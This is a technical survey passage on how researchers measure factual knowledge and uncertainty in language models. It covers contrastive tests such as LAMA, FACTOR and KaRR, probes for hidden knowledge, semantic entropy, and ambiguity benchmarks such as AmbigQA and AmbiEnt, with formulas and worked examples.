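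LAMA works poorly when several answers are valid. BERT-large scored 74.5% on relations that pair each subject with one answer, such as capitals, and 24.3% on those that link many subjects to many answers. For "English bulldog is a subclass of", it ranked "dogs" first and the stored answer, "dog", third, which counts as a failure. Petroni and colleagues removed other valid answers from the ranking, but only those listed in their data.

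A high rank can also come from words that often occur together. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might have learned such associations without "understanding" the sentences that state the facts. For example, a model could guess that the actor Jean Marais spoke French just because the name looks French.

LAMA also accepts only single-token answers, and its method suits masked models like BERT. *BEAR* (2024) removes both restrictions by writing a complete statement for each answer in a fixed list and ranking the statements by probability. Common associations still affect the ranking.

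### Contrastive Knowledge Assessment

Dong, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models*, addressed that effect by keeping the subject and the answer fixed and changing the relation between them. If $s$ is the subject, $r$ the true relation, $r'$ a false one and $o$ the answer, their score is

$$\text{CKA}(s,r,o)=\frac{P(o\mid s,r)+\alpha}{\mathbb{E}_{r'}\left[P(o\mid s,r')\right]+\alpha}$$

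The denominator averages over several false relations, three in Dong and colleagues' experiments. The constant $\alpha$ keeps the ratio from becoming extreme when all the probabilities are tiny. A score below 1 means the model gives the answer less probability after the true relation than after the false ones, and they count the fact as not learned.

Suppose a model gives "Czech Republic" a probability of 0.020 after "Germany shares a border with", and 0.003, 0.005 and 0.007 after three phrases that contradict the fact. The last three average 0.005, so with $\alpha$ at zero the score is 0.020 / 0.005 = 4. The model passes even if it ranks France and Austria higher, so the test still works when a prompt has several correct answers.

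In the paper's examples, the Czech Republic scored 4.45 although it was not among the model's top three answers. The opposite happened with Adi Shankara, a Hindu philosopher. The model ranked "Hindu" first after "is affiliated with the", so it would pass LAMA, but it did the same after "is against the". The score was 0.98, just below the threshold.

By this measure, Google's T5-base failed on 48% of a sample of 100 facts and 51% of a sample of 1,000. T5-large failed on 46% and 45%. A model that ignored the relation would tend to score close to 1 and could easily land just above or just below it, so failure rates near 50% suggest that these models made little use of the relation.

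Dong and colleagues then tried two ways of teaching T5-large the facts it had failed. In the sample of 100, the results were almost the same on the contrastive test but very different on perplexity, which they measured on text with randomly masked words:

| T5-large | Facts failed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.2% | 92.5 |
| With a small added network trained on the facts | 15.2% | 44.2 |
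| With all its parameters trained further on the facts | 14.6% | 477.2 |

The second method probably damaged the model's general ability to predict text while teaching it a few facts. A developer who looked only at perplexity would have missed that both methods taught the model about the same number of facts.

### Changing the answer instead of the relation

*Polyglot or Not?* (Schott, Furman and Bhat, 2023) compared true statements with false ones that differed only in the answer, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Italy". It covered 303,000 facts in 20 languages, and guessing would score 50%. Meta's LLaMA-33B preferred the true answer for 89% of facts in English but averaged 79% across all the languages. The multilingual model mT5-XL averaged 52.5%.

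False answers are easier to produce than false relations, but changing the answer lets word frequency affect the comparison again. "France" and "Italy" can differ in how common they are or how often they appear near "Paris". LLaMA, for instance, gave "Europe" a higher probability than "Antarctica" as the continent of Cape Monaco, which is in Antarctica but has a Wikipedia page that mentions many European people and places. When only the relation changes, the same answer appears in the numerator and the denominator, so a general tendency to predict that word mostly cancels out.

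### FACTOR

Tests built from short database facts say little about how a model continues a real document. FACTOR, by Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, instead turns any collection of factual documents into a contrastive test. It has four steps:

1. Choose one sentence of at least ten words from each document. This is the true completion, and all the preceding text is the prompt.
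2. Ask another model, OpenAI's InstructGPT, to write contradictory versions with small changes.
3. Use two more models to discard versions that do not contradict the original or are not fluent.
4. Keep three false versions, with different kinds of error where possible.

In one article, a sentence about an official named Donne reads, "After completing his term, he became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985." Three false versions change the year to 1987, replace "became" with "declined the position of", or replace "After" with "Before". A model passes if it gives the true sentence a higher average log-probability per token than any of the false ones, so guessing would score 25%.

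Each false sentence differs only slightly from the true one, so a model can't pass just by rejecting sentences that are clumsy or about something else. People who checked a sample from Wikipedia found that 97.6% of the versions meant to be false were false, and 94% were fluent. But about one in eight contradicted itself, so a model could reject it without knowing the fact.

Across the models tested, FACTOR scores and perplexity on Wikipedia were highly correlated, but they sometimes disagreed:

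| Model | Perplexity | FACTOR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 7.4 | 53.5% |
| OPT-66B | 7.6 | 57.7% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 9.0 | 46.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 10.1 | 46.6% |

With 2,994 questions, each accuracy has a sampling error of about one percentage point, so the two smaller models are tied on FACTOR despite their different perplexities. OPT-66B's lead over GPT-J is too large to be due to chance.

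To test whether FACTOR or perplexity better predicted how often models would write true statements, Muhlgay and colleagues gave GPT-J and OPT-66B the start of each sentence, up to the point where the true and false versions diverge, and let them continue. People then judged whether the result agreed with the fact. Of the continuations that mentioned the fact, 38.8% of OPT-66B's and 24.8% of GPT-J's were true. FACTOR predicted this difference and perplexity did not, though the comparison covers only one pair of models.

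### What a minimal pair controls for

Linguists had used similar comparisons to test grammar, with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one small respect, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". According to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026), Marvin and Linzen introduced the method as a systematic test of language models in 2018, and the benchmark BLiMP later expanded it to 67,000 pairs.

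The probability of a sentence depends both on how likely anyone is to express its message and on whether they express it grammatically. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that this is why there should be no threshold that the probabilities of all grammatical sentences exceed. Critics of comparing matched sentences object that a model with real knowledge of grammar should have such a threshold, because people can judge a sentence without seeing a matched one.

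Let $P(m)$ be the probability of the message, $\epsilon$ the small chance of making an error and $K$ the number of possible errors. If other messages contribute little, their model gives approximately

$$P(\text{grammatical})\approx P(m)(1-\epsilon),\qquad P(\text{one error})\approx P(m)\,\frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}{K}$$

Dividing the first by the second gives $K/\epsilon$, and $P(m)$ cancels out. If 1% of sentences contain an error and there are ten possible errors, the grammatical version is 1,000 times as likely, however common the message is. If the two sentences don't share a message, the ungrammatical one can be more probable. For example, "He went to the store herself" may be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because few people write about anyone called Cordelia. Hu and colleagues found support for their account in 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese,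 including the prediction that probability would poorly separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when they weren't paired.

This justification applies only partly to facts. A true statement and a false one express different messages, so $P(m)$ does not cancel. Comparing them measures how much more probable the true message is, which depends partly on how often people write each one. Matching the statements in length and style removes other influences, but not the effect of a myth's popularity.

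Katz extended the method to rating scales, for judgements with more than two options. The researcher prompts the model for a rating from 1 to 5, for example of how strongly a sentence expresses a cause, and records the surprisal of each number. The number with the lowest surprisal is the model's preferred rating. The entropy across the scale tended to be higher for ambiguous items than for easy ones.

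### Which words cause the preference

*Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* uses token-level perplexity to locate the words that cause a preference. The researchers mark the pivotal tokens, such as "herself" and "himself", then add up the absolute differences in perplexity at those tokens and divide by the total difference. If the pivotal tokens account for 4 units of a total difference of 8, their share is 50%.

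They applied this to four base models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. On two BLiMP tasks, the pivotal tokens explained at most half of the difference. On a test of ambiguous sentences, these tokens explained more of it, and sometimes all of it.

A control task used lists of nonsense words, with a real word in one list. Most of the difference came from the real word, as expected, but the models' accuracy changed sharply with the order of the lists in the prompt. Accuracy can therefore be low for reasons unrelated to the contrast being tested.

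A proportion below 100% does not prove that a model relies on the wrong cues, because even a model with perfect grammar may predict later words differently after "himself" than after "herself". The diagnostic is most useful for finding unexpected effects. For example, in sentences about stereotypes, part of the difference came from the full stop in all four models. The diagnostic requires a contrast that depends on a few identifiable words, which is doubtful for stereotypes.

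### Knowledge that a model encodes but does not express

The tests so far compare one or a few true statements with a handful of false ones. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact over all pairs of a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. If $\Omega$ is the set of these pairs and $S(q,a)$ is a score for answer $a$ to question $q$, then

$$K_q=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

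The metric is the share of pairs in which the correct answer $a$ scores higher than the wrong answer $\tilde a$. The full definition also averages over different phrasings of the question, but the experiments used only one phrasing.

The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from its internal state, the numbers it computes while processing the text. To get a score from the internal state, Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether an answer is correct. They call knowledge hidden if the probe ranks answers better than any score based on output probabilities.

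One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same code. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
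| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Gemma would have written "BMW" about three times in four, but the probe ranked all eight pairs correctly from the model's internal state.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions, sampling up to 1,000 answers to each. The probe's average score was 40% higher than the best output-based method's. The gap is relative, so if the output-based method had ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, the probe would have ranked 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

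The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the probe was trained on labelled answers to other questions and the output-based scores had no such training. Researchers also disagree about what probes detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that models recall true facts and produce false but closely associated ones through nearly the same internal process. It concludes that internal states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. That conclusion does not hold in every case, because confusing the Volvo B58 with BMW's engine looks like an error of association, yet the probe separated the answers.

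*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested whether a model's internal state reveals more about whether its answers are correct than another model's state does. On questions where the models disagreed, the model's own state had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematical reasoning. Much of what a probe detects may therefore be information that other models share.

### The choice of false alternatives

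A model can pass a contrastive test just because its probability of giving a false answer is split among many alternatives. Suppose it assigns 30% probability to the true answer and 7% to each of ten false ones. The true answer is more probable than any single false one, so the model passes every pairwise comparison, but an answer sampled from it will be false 70% of the time.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, measured this effect by training small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. If the error can take $N$ forms, a model that only copies these frequencies gives the correct solution 0.5 and each wrong one $0.5/N$. It therefore wins every comparison when $N$ is at least 2, without having any preference for the truth. Adding up all the possible errors removes the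 advantage. If $c$ is the probability of the correct solution and $w_1,\dots,w_N$ are those of the wrong ones, the correct share is

$$\frac{c}{c+w_1+\dots+w_N}$$

A model that copies frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure. With random errors, an 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct solution in 87.4% of pairs, but the correct share was 59.0%. In another experiment, using two false rules instead of one raised a smaller model's pairwise accuracy from 47% to 79%, while the correct share stayed at about 48%.

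When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the models generally showed no preference for the correct ones. A widely repeated myth is more like a consistent false rule than like random mistakes. These were small models trained only on artificial problems, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

Nobody can list every possible falsehood about an ordinary fact, so Gekhman and colleagues sampled wrong answers from the model itself to find the ones it was most likely to give. Randomly chosen alternatives would be easier to reject and would make a model look more knowledgeable.

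### The choice of wording

Results also change with the phrasing of the true statement. Petroni and colleagues described LAMA's scores as a lower bound, since a better phrasing might bring out the right answer. But a single phrasing can also overstate a model's knowledge. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models* that Alpaca-7B gave Shakespeare's job as "playwright" when the prompt used his name, but as "boatman" when it used "Swan of Avon" instead.

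Their method, KaRR, combines many names for each subject and answer with an average of about six phrasings for each relation. It then compares the probability of the answer with what it would be if the prompt left out either the relation or the subject:

$$\text{KaRR}=\frac{P(o\mid s,r)}{\sqrt{P(o\mid s)\,P(o\mid r)}}$$

If "playwright" has a probability of 0.3 given both Shakespeare and the relation "occupation", 0.01 given only Shakespeare and 0.0025 given only the relation, the score is 60. The researchers set the threshold at 22 so that the share of facts that GPT2-XL passed would match people's judgements of a sample of its answers.

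On 410 facts, KaRR's rank correlation with human ratings of GPT2-XL's knowledge was 0.43, compared with 0.17 for LAMA. The researchers also made up false statements using common answers. LAMA counted 64% of them as known when any answer in the top ten was enough, and 3.8% when only the top answer was. KaRR counted 1.9% as known.

The scoring formula also affects the ranking. Multiplying token probabilities penalizes long answers, while averaging their logarithms can favour answers that are long but easy to complete. In the Volvo example, averaging reduced the number of correctly ranked pairs from three to two. A model may also divide its probability among several wordings of one correct answer, so that each scores lower than a wrong answer with only one common wording.

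### Ranking a true statement and writing one

Even a well-designed contrastive test supplies the true statement, whereas a model answering a question has to produce it. In the FACTOR experiment, when OPT-66B had ranked the true version of a fact above the false one, it wrote a true continuation only 46.6% of the time, excluding continuations that did not mention the fact. When it had ranked them wrongly, it wrote a true continuation 4.6% of the time. Krestnikov's model preferred the correct solution in 87.4% of pairs but solved only 52.8% of test problems by itself.

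*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that asks models to answer questions as someone from a particular time between 1831 and 1930 would have, found a similar difference. It first scored openly available models by the probability they gave to authentic answers and to false or anachronistic ones. Talkie 1930, a model trained only on historical text, did best. It chose the authentic answer for 39.5% of fill-in questions, compared with 10.8% for the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B. But when models had to write their own answers, those trained only on historical text could not compete with commercial ones. Reasoning models could also usually recognize the weakness of their own answers.

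The first comparison left out the commercial models because scoring by probability requires access that their developers may not provide. Even with access, the probability of a short answer is hard to interpret when a model writes out its reasoning first, so researchers usually have to grade the written answers instead.

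## Ambiguity and questions with several right answers

A language model may spread its probability over several answers because it hasn't learned which one is right, because one answer has several wordings, because several answers are right, or because the question has several meanings. Perplexity can be the same in all four cases. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, which removes the effect of wording. But it doesn't distinguish a lack of knowledge from a question with several right answers, and it is often low when the model's answers mostly follow one reading of an unclear question.

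### Four reasons for an uncertain prediction

Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The entropy is

$$-(0.5\ln 0.5+0.3\ln 0.3+0.2\ln 0.2)\approx 1.03\text{ nats}$$

Its exponential is 2.8, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely answers. If each answer is a single token, perplexity is 2 when the reference answer is the first one and 5 when it is the third. These figures depend only on the probabilities, so they would be the same for all of these questions:

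| Reason for the spread | Question | Three answers | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several wordings | What is the capital of France? | "Paris", "It's Paris", "France's capital Paris" | Answer in any wording |
| Several valid answers | What is one component of the fire triangle? | Heat, fuel, oxygen | Give any of them |
| Several readings | When does the new *Family Guy* season come out? | The dates for seasons 14, 15 and 16 | Ask which season |
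| Ignorance | When was a little-known person born? | 1931, 1934, 1938 | Look it up or abstain |

The three answers about Paris mean the same thing, so their probabilities add up to 1 and the uncertainty about meaning is zero. For the other questions, that uncertainty is still 1.03 nats. In ordinary held-out text, this kind of legitimate variation is part of the entropy of the source, which no model can remove.

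### Competition between wordings

Many multiple-choice tests treat the listed answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can select a wrong answer. One question asks what someone who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is right but not listed. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", the correct option, so "puddle" may get a higher probability.

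Their correction divides an answer's probability after the question, $x$, by its probability after a short neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:":

$$\text{score}(y)=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid x_{\text{neutral}})}$$

Suppose "puddle" has a probability of 0.004 after the question and 0.0002 after the neutral prompt, which gives a score of 20. "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of only 0.002 after the question, but 0.00001 after the neutral prompt, so it ranks higher with a score of 200.

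Holtzman and colleagues compared scoring methods on 16 test sets with eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The correction was best or tied for best on between 62.5% and 87% of the sets, depending on the model. These are some of the accuracies for the largest GPT-3:

| Test | Raw probability | Average log-probability per token | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
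| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

In HellaSwag, the model must choose the best ending to a passage, and many of the wrong endings are strange even without the passage. The correction removes that clue, because a strange ending is also improbable after the neutral prompt. In ARC Easy, the correct answers seem to be stock phrases more often than the wrong ones, and stock phrases are likely with or without the question.

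To test whether competition between wordings was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in COPA, a test of causes and effects. They scored "the bar closed" after each possible cause, instead of scoring the causes after "the bar closed". In one example, changing "it was 3 AM" to "it was 3:30AM" lowered the answer's log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original version, while the score in the reversed version stayed at about −12. But across the whole test, reversal raised the accuracy of raw probability for only four of the eight models and lowered it for three, so this is weak evidence for their explanation.

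Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that competition can't change a model's choice if the probability outside the list of options is smaller than the gap between the top two. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for answers that aren't on the list. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still win.

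Listing the options in the prompt moves probability onto them. When the prompt also included two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of predictions by the instruction-tuned models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested. Dividing by the neutral probability generally lowered accuracy for models that benefited from seeing the options. It also penalizes answers that fit many questions, since these are likely after the neutral prompt too. Some base models, such as OPT-30B, became less accurate when the prompt listed the options, so the correction is more useful for models that have to answer without seeing them.

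### How semantic entropy works

Open questions have no list of options to compare. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, instead let the model answer repeatedly and measured how much the meaning varied. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw several answers to the same question at random from the model's probabilities. They used ten.
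2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model, GPT-3.5, makes this judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, then rescale the totals to sum to 1.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups.

If $P(c\mid x)$ is the probability of group $c$ given question $x$, the result is

$$\text{SE}(x)=-\sum_c P(c\mid x)\log P(c\mid x)$$

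If the first two answers in the earlier example mean the same thing and the third does not, the two groups have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The semantic entropy is then 0.50 nats, about half the entropy over wordings. When a developer does not reveal probabilities, a researcher can count the answers in each group instead. Seven answers in one group and three in another give 0.61 nats. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting worked about as well as using probabilities.

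A study of semantic entropy tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google search queries and mathematical word problems. Each method's score was the chance that it gave a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state gave 0.687.

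"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" splits biographies written by GPT-4 into claims and has a model write questions that each claim would answer. It then draws three new answers to each question and computes semantic entropy over these and the original claim. Regenerating each sentence would not work, because a new sentence might describe the person's family instead of their job.

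The grouping can also be wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". The program put these in separate groups, so semantic entropy was high even though all the answers agreed with the reference answer.

### Consistent errors

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. For example, a model may correctly name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib in one attempt and give a similar but wrong name in another. An error that a model repeats every time has a semantic entropy of zero.

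*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that the share of wrong answers for which all samples fell into one group ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on a set of financial summaries. Token probabilities still helped in some of these cases. On six of the seven datasets, the median token uncertainty was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. But between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers had less token uncertainty than the median right answer, so combining the two measures still misses some errors.

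*BEACON* (2026) reports that semantic entropy alone scored only 0.595 on its benchmark, where guessing scores 0.5. A combination of 31 features, including semantic entropy, reached 0.825 in its best run. *Position*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, calls most current uncertainty methods "just unsupervised clustering algorithms". It argues that they measure whether a model's answers agree with each other rather than with the facts. This is a fair description of semantic entropy, but agreement was still informative in the 2024 experiments because many of the models' errors varied between attempts.

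*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduced the computation needed to estimate semantic entropy. The first introduced simple classifiers that estimate it from a model's internal state, without repeated sampling, and the second used Bayesian statistics. Both methods still estimate semantic entropy, so neither helps with errors that a model makes consistently.

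### Several valid answers and unclear questions

Yang, Yoo and Lee pointed out in *MAQA* that most tests of uncertainty measures have used questions with a single right answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared three versions of the same 539 questions. In the first version, each question had one right answer. In the second, each question had several, and any of them was accepted, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." In the third, GPT-5 and human annotators removed details until no reading was more likely than another, and the only correct response was to ask for clarification.

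The study tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models. Its score shows how well a measure identifies which responses to reject. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0. Perplexity here is the perplexity of the model's own answer, not of held-out text:

| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.556 | 0.372 | 0.415 |
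| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 measures did worse on average when ignorance was not the only source of uncertainty. If a question has $N$ equally likely valid answers, right answers look uncertain because each has a probability of $1/N$ and a surprisal of $\log N$, even if the model knows them all. Unclear questions had the opposite effect, because the models usually picked one reading and repeated it, so their uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers.

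The effect of having several valid answers varied by model. For Qwen-2.5-14B, seven of the 16 measures did slightly better on these questions than on those with one right answer. The ambiguous questions are harder than many real ones because the annotators removed any natural default reading. For an everyday question, a model that guesses the most common meaning will often be right.

### AmbigQA

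Real questions are often ambiguous. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) examined 14,042 Google searches from a benchmark that assumed each had one answer. Paid workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer and rewrote the question to fit each one. For example, the release date of the first Harry Potter film could be 4 November 2001, when it premiered in London, or 16 November, when it went on general release. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had several answers.

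A benchmark that stores only one of these dates would count the other as an error. A model that gave most of its probability to the other date would have high perplexity on the stored one, even though it might have learned both.

People also find such ambiguity hard to spot. When two workers separately listed the answers to a question, their lists had an average F1 score of 61, where 100 means full agreement. Often the question looked clear until a worker had read about the subject. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity that people need such knowledge to notice from ambiguity that is obvious from the wording, as in "Who won?". It treats open questions with many valid answers as unambiguous, since the user has nothing to clarify.

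### AmbiEnt

While AmbigQA covers different answers to a question, AmbiEnt, from *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), covers different meanings of a sentence. It uses pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" contradicts "The cat was not hit by a car" if "I'm afraid" means "I'm sorry to say", but leaves it open if "I'm afraid" means "I'm worried".

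Liu and colleagues wrote or collected 142 pairs themselves. For the rest, they started from pairs in an earlier dataset, WANLI, on which annotators had disagreed, and used OpenAI's InstructGPT to write similar ones. They kept the pairs for which a classifier gave at least 5% probability to more than one label. Two linguistics students then labelled each pair and rewrote ambiguous sentences to make each meaning clear, and the researchers checked the results. Of the 1,645 final pairs, 35% are ambiguous.

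One of their tests measures whether a model's predictions allow for every meaning. It works as follows:

1. Take a clear rewrite $d_i$ of the ambiguous sentence $a$, and have the model write 100 continuations of it.
2. Measure how much less probable each continuation $c$ is after the ambiguous sentence, using $\log P(c\mid d_i)-\log P(c\mid a)$. The average estimates the divergence between the two sets of predictions.
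3. Do the same for the other rewrites, and for a distractor in which a different noun replaces one in the original, such as "library" for "school".
4. The model passes if the divergence is smaller for every true meaning than for the distractor.

Suppose a model's predictions after an ambiguous sentence $a$ are a mixture of its predictions after unambiguous versions $d_i$, with weight $w_i$ on meaning $i$. Then $P(c\mid a)\ge w_iP(c\mid d_i)$ for any continuation $c$, so the divergence for that meaning is at most $-\log w_i$. This limit is 0.69 nats for each of two equally likely meanings, but it rises to 4.6 nats for a meaning with a weight of only 0.01.

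FLAN-T5 passed on 81.0% of ambiguous sentences, GPT-3 on 75.7%, InstructGPT on 71.4% and LLaMA-65B on 68.9%. Chance would give 32.8%. But a model might pass just by matching the topic, since the distractor changes a noun and its continuations may be about a different topic. Differences in style between the original and the rewrites can also affect the result.

The same models did much worse when they had to describe the meanings. Human judges accepted none of FLAN-T5's attempts to rewrite a sentence for each meaning. They accepted 32% of GPT-4's attempts and about 90% of the dataset's own rewrites. Liu and colleagues could not include GPT-4 in the continuation test because OpenAI did not provide the necessary probabilities. On true-or-false questions about possible meanings, GPT-4 scored 63%, against 50% for guessing. For 76% of pairs of meanings, it answered that a sentence could have either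 meaning but also that each was the only possible one.

### Recognizing ambiguity and asking about it

Newer studies have tested whether models ask for clarification, so their results are not directly comparable with GPT-4's scores on AmbiEnt. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can recognize that a question is ambiguous when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when answering it.

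*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two open models up to ten turns with a simulated user. The prompts did not say that the questions were ambiguous. The models tended to answer in the first turn, often based on a wrong assumption. They rarely asked the user irrelevant or repeated questions. On AmbigQA, the open models were about half as accurate as the other two, even though the simulated user corrected wrong assumptions.

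These results concern behaviour, which depends on post-training and on the prompt. A model's probabilities may reflect both meanings of a question even if its output never includes a clarifying question.

### When human judges disagree

When people disagree about an answer, researchers can judge a model's probabilities against the split in human judgements. Liu and colleagues asked nine people whether "John and Anna are married" contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple". Five said the first statement left the second open, and four said the two contradicted each other. An ordinary accuracy test would keep only the majority answer. Many researchers instead train or test models on the whole distribution of human judgements.

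When nine judgements are split five to four between two labels, a model whose probabilities match the split has an average loss of 0.69 nats per judgement, while a model that gives the majority label a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of 1.36 nats. Both models choose the majority label, so an accuracy test would not distinguish them.

However, a split vote does not show whether people read the sentence differently, understood the task differently or held different opinions. For AmbiEnt's ambiguous sentences, people disagreed mainly because they read them differently. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.12 for the original sentences and 0.67 for the rewritten ones. When the first sentence read "John and Anna are married to each other", all nine people called the pair a contradiction.

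Liu and colleagues therefore argue that a model should predict the set of labels that fit at least one reading, rather than the proportion of people who choose each label. In their tests, two classifiers trained to match human distributions found the exact set for 21% and 24% of the pairs, compared with 44% for a classifier trained to predict sets and 14% for guessing. The set-predicting classifier had an advantage because its training data came from WANLI, the source of most AmbiEnt pairs. Matching the distribution is still more suitable when the disagreement is a matter of opinion, since rewriting the sentence would not settle it.

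### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Researchers often divide uncertainty into a reducible part, which more data or a better model could remove, and an irreducible part, which would remain. (The technical terms are epistemic and aleatoric.) Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, apply the division of loss into entropy and divergence to the meanings of answers. If $p^*$ is the true distribution of answers and $p$ is the model's, then

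$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p(y)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{irreducible}}+\underbrace{D(p^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{reducible}}$$

When a question has one right answer, the irreducible part of the loss is zero and the reducible part is the surprisal of that answer. If the model gives no answer a probability above 0.5, the right one doesn't get more than 0.5 either, so the reducible part is at least 0.69 nats. High entropy in the prediction therefore guarantees that the model has something to learn. A low-entropy prediction can be right or wrong, but it can't often be wrong if the model's average loss is low.

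These links no longer hold when several answers are right. If the model again gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the true distribution is the same, the reducible part is zero. If the third answer is the only right one, the reducible part is $-\ln 0.2\approx 1.61$ nats. The model's output is the same in both cases, so no calculation from that output alone can distinguish them. With $K$ answers, the least likely has a probability of at most $1/K$, so the reducible part is at least $\log K$ if that answer is the only right one.

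To test this on real questions, Tomov and colleagues estimated true distributions from how often Wikipedia states each answer. Asked to name a princess in *Frozen*, a model should say Elsa 67% of the time and Anna 33%, by this estimate. They then measured how often a higher uncertainty score went with a larger reducible part, across six models. Guessing would give 0.5:

| Question set | Semantic entropy | Disagreement among three models |
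|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, one right answer | 0.73–0.91 | 0.85–0.87 |
| AmbigQA, with estimated distributions | 0.57–0.67 | 0.58–0.60 |
| MAQA, with estimated distributions | 0.52–0.59 | 0.50–0.51 |

Using the estimated distributions as the standard is open to objection, because a model that gives a correct answer, "Elsa", 99% of the time would still have about 0.89 nats of reducible uncertainty. *Why Don't You Know?* avoids this problem by accepting any valid answer. It also found that semantic entropy did worse on questions with several valid answers.

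Using several models does not reliably separate reducible uncertainty from ambiguity. The usual Bayesian method estimates reducible uncertainty as the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average of their separate entropies. If three models are each certain of a different answer, this estimate reaches its maximum, $\log 3$, which would normally indicate ignorance. But if the three answers are equally common in the true distribution, the average prediction matches that distribution exactly, and its reducible uncertainty is zero.

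The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty also depends on the available information. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the example of two groups that overlap on one measurement but separate when a second is added. Similarly, uncertainty about the Harry Potter film's release date is irreducible until the user says whether they mean the premiere. The survey *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) describes this two-way division as too crude for language models.

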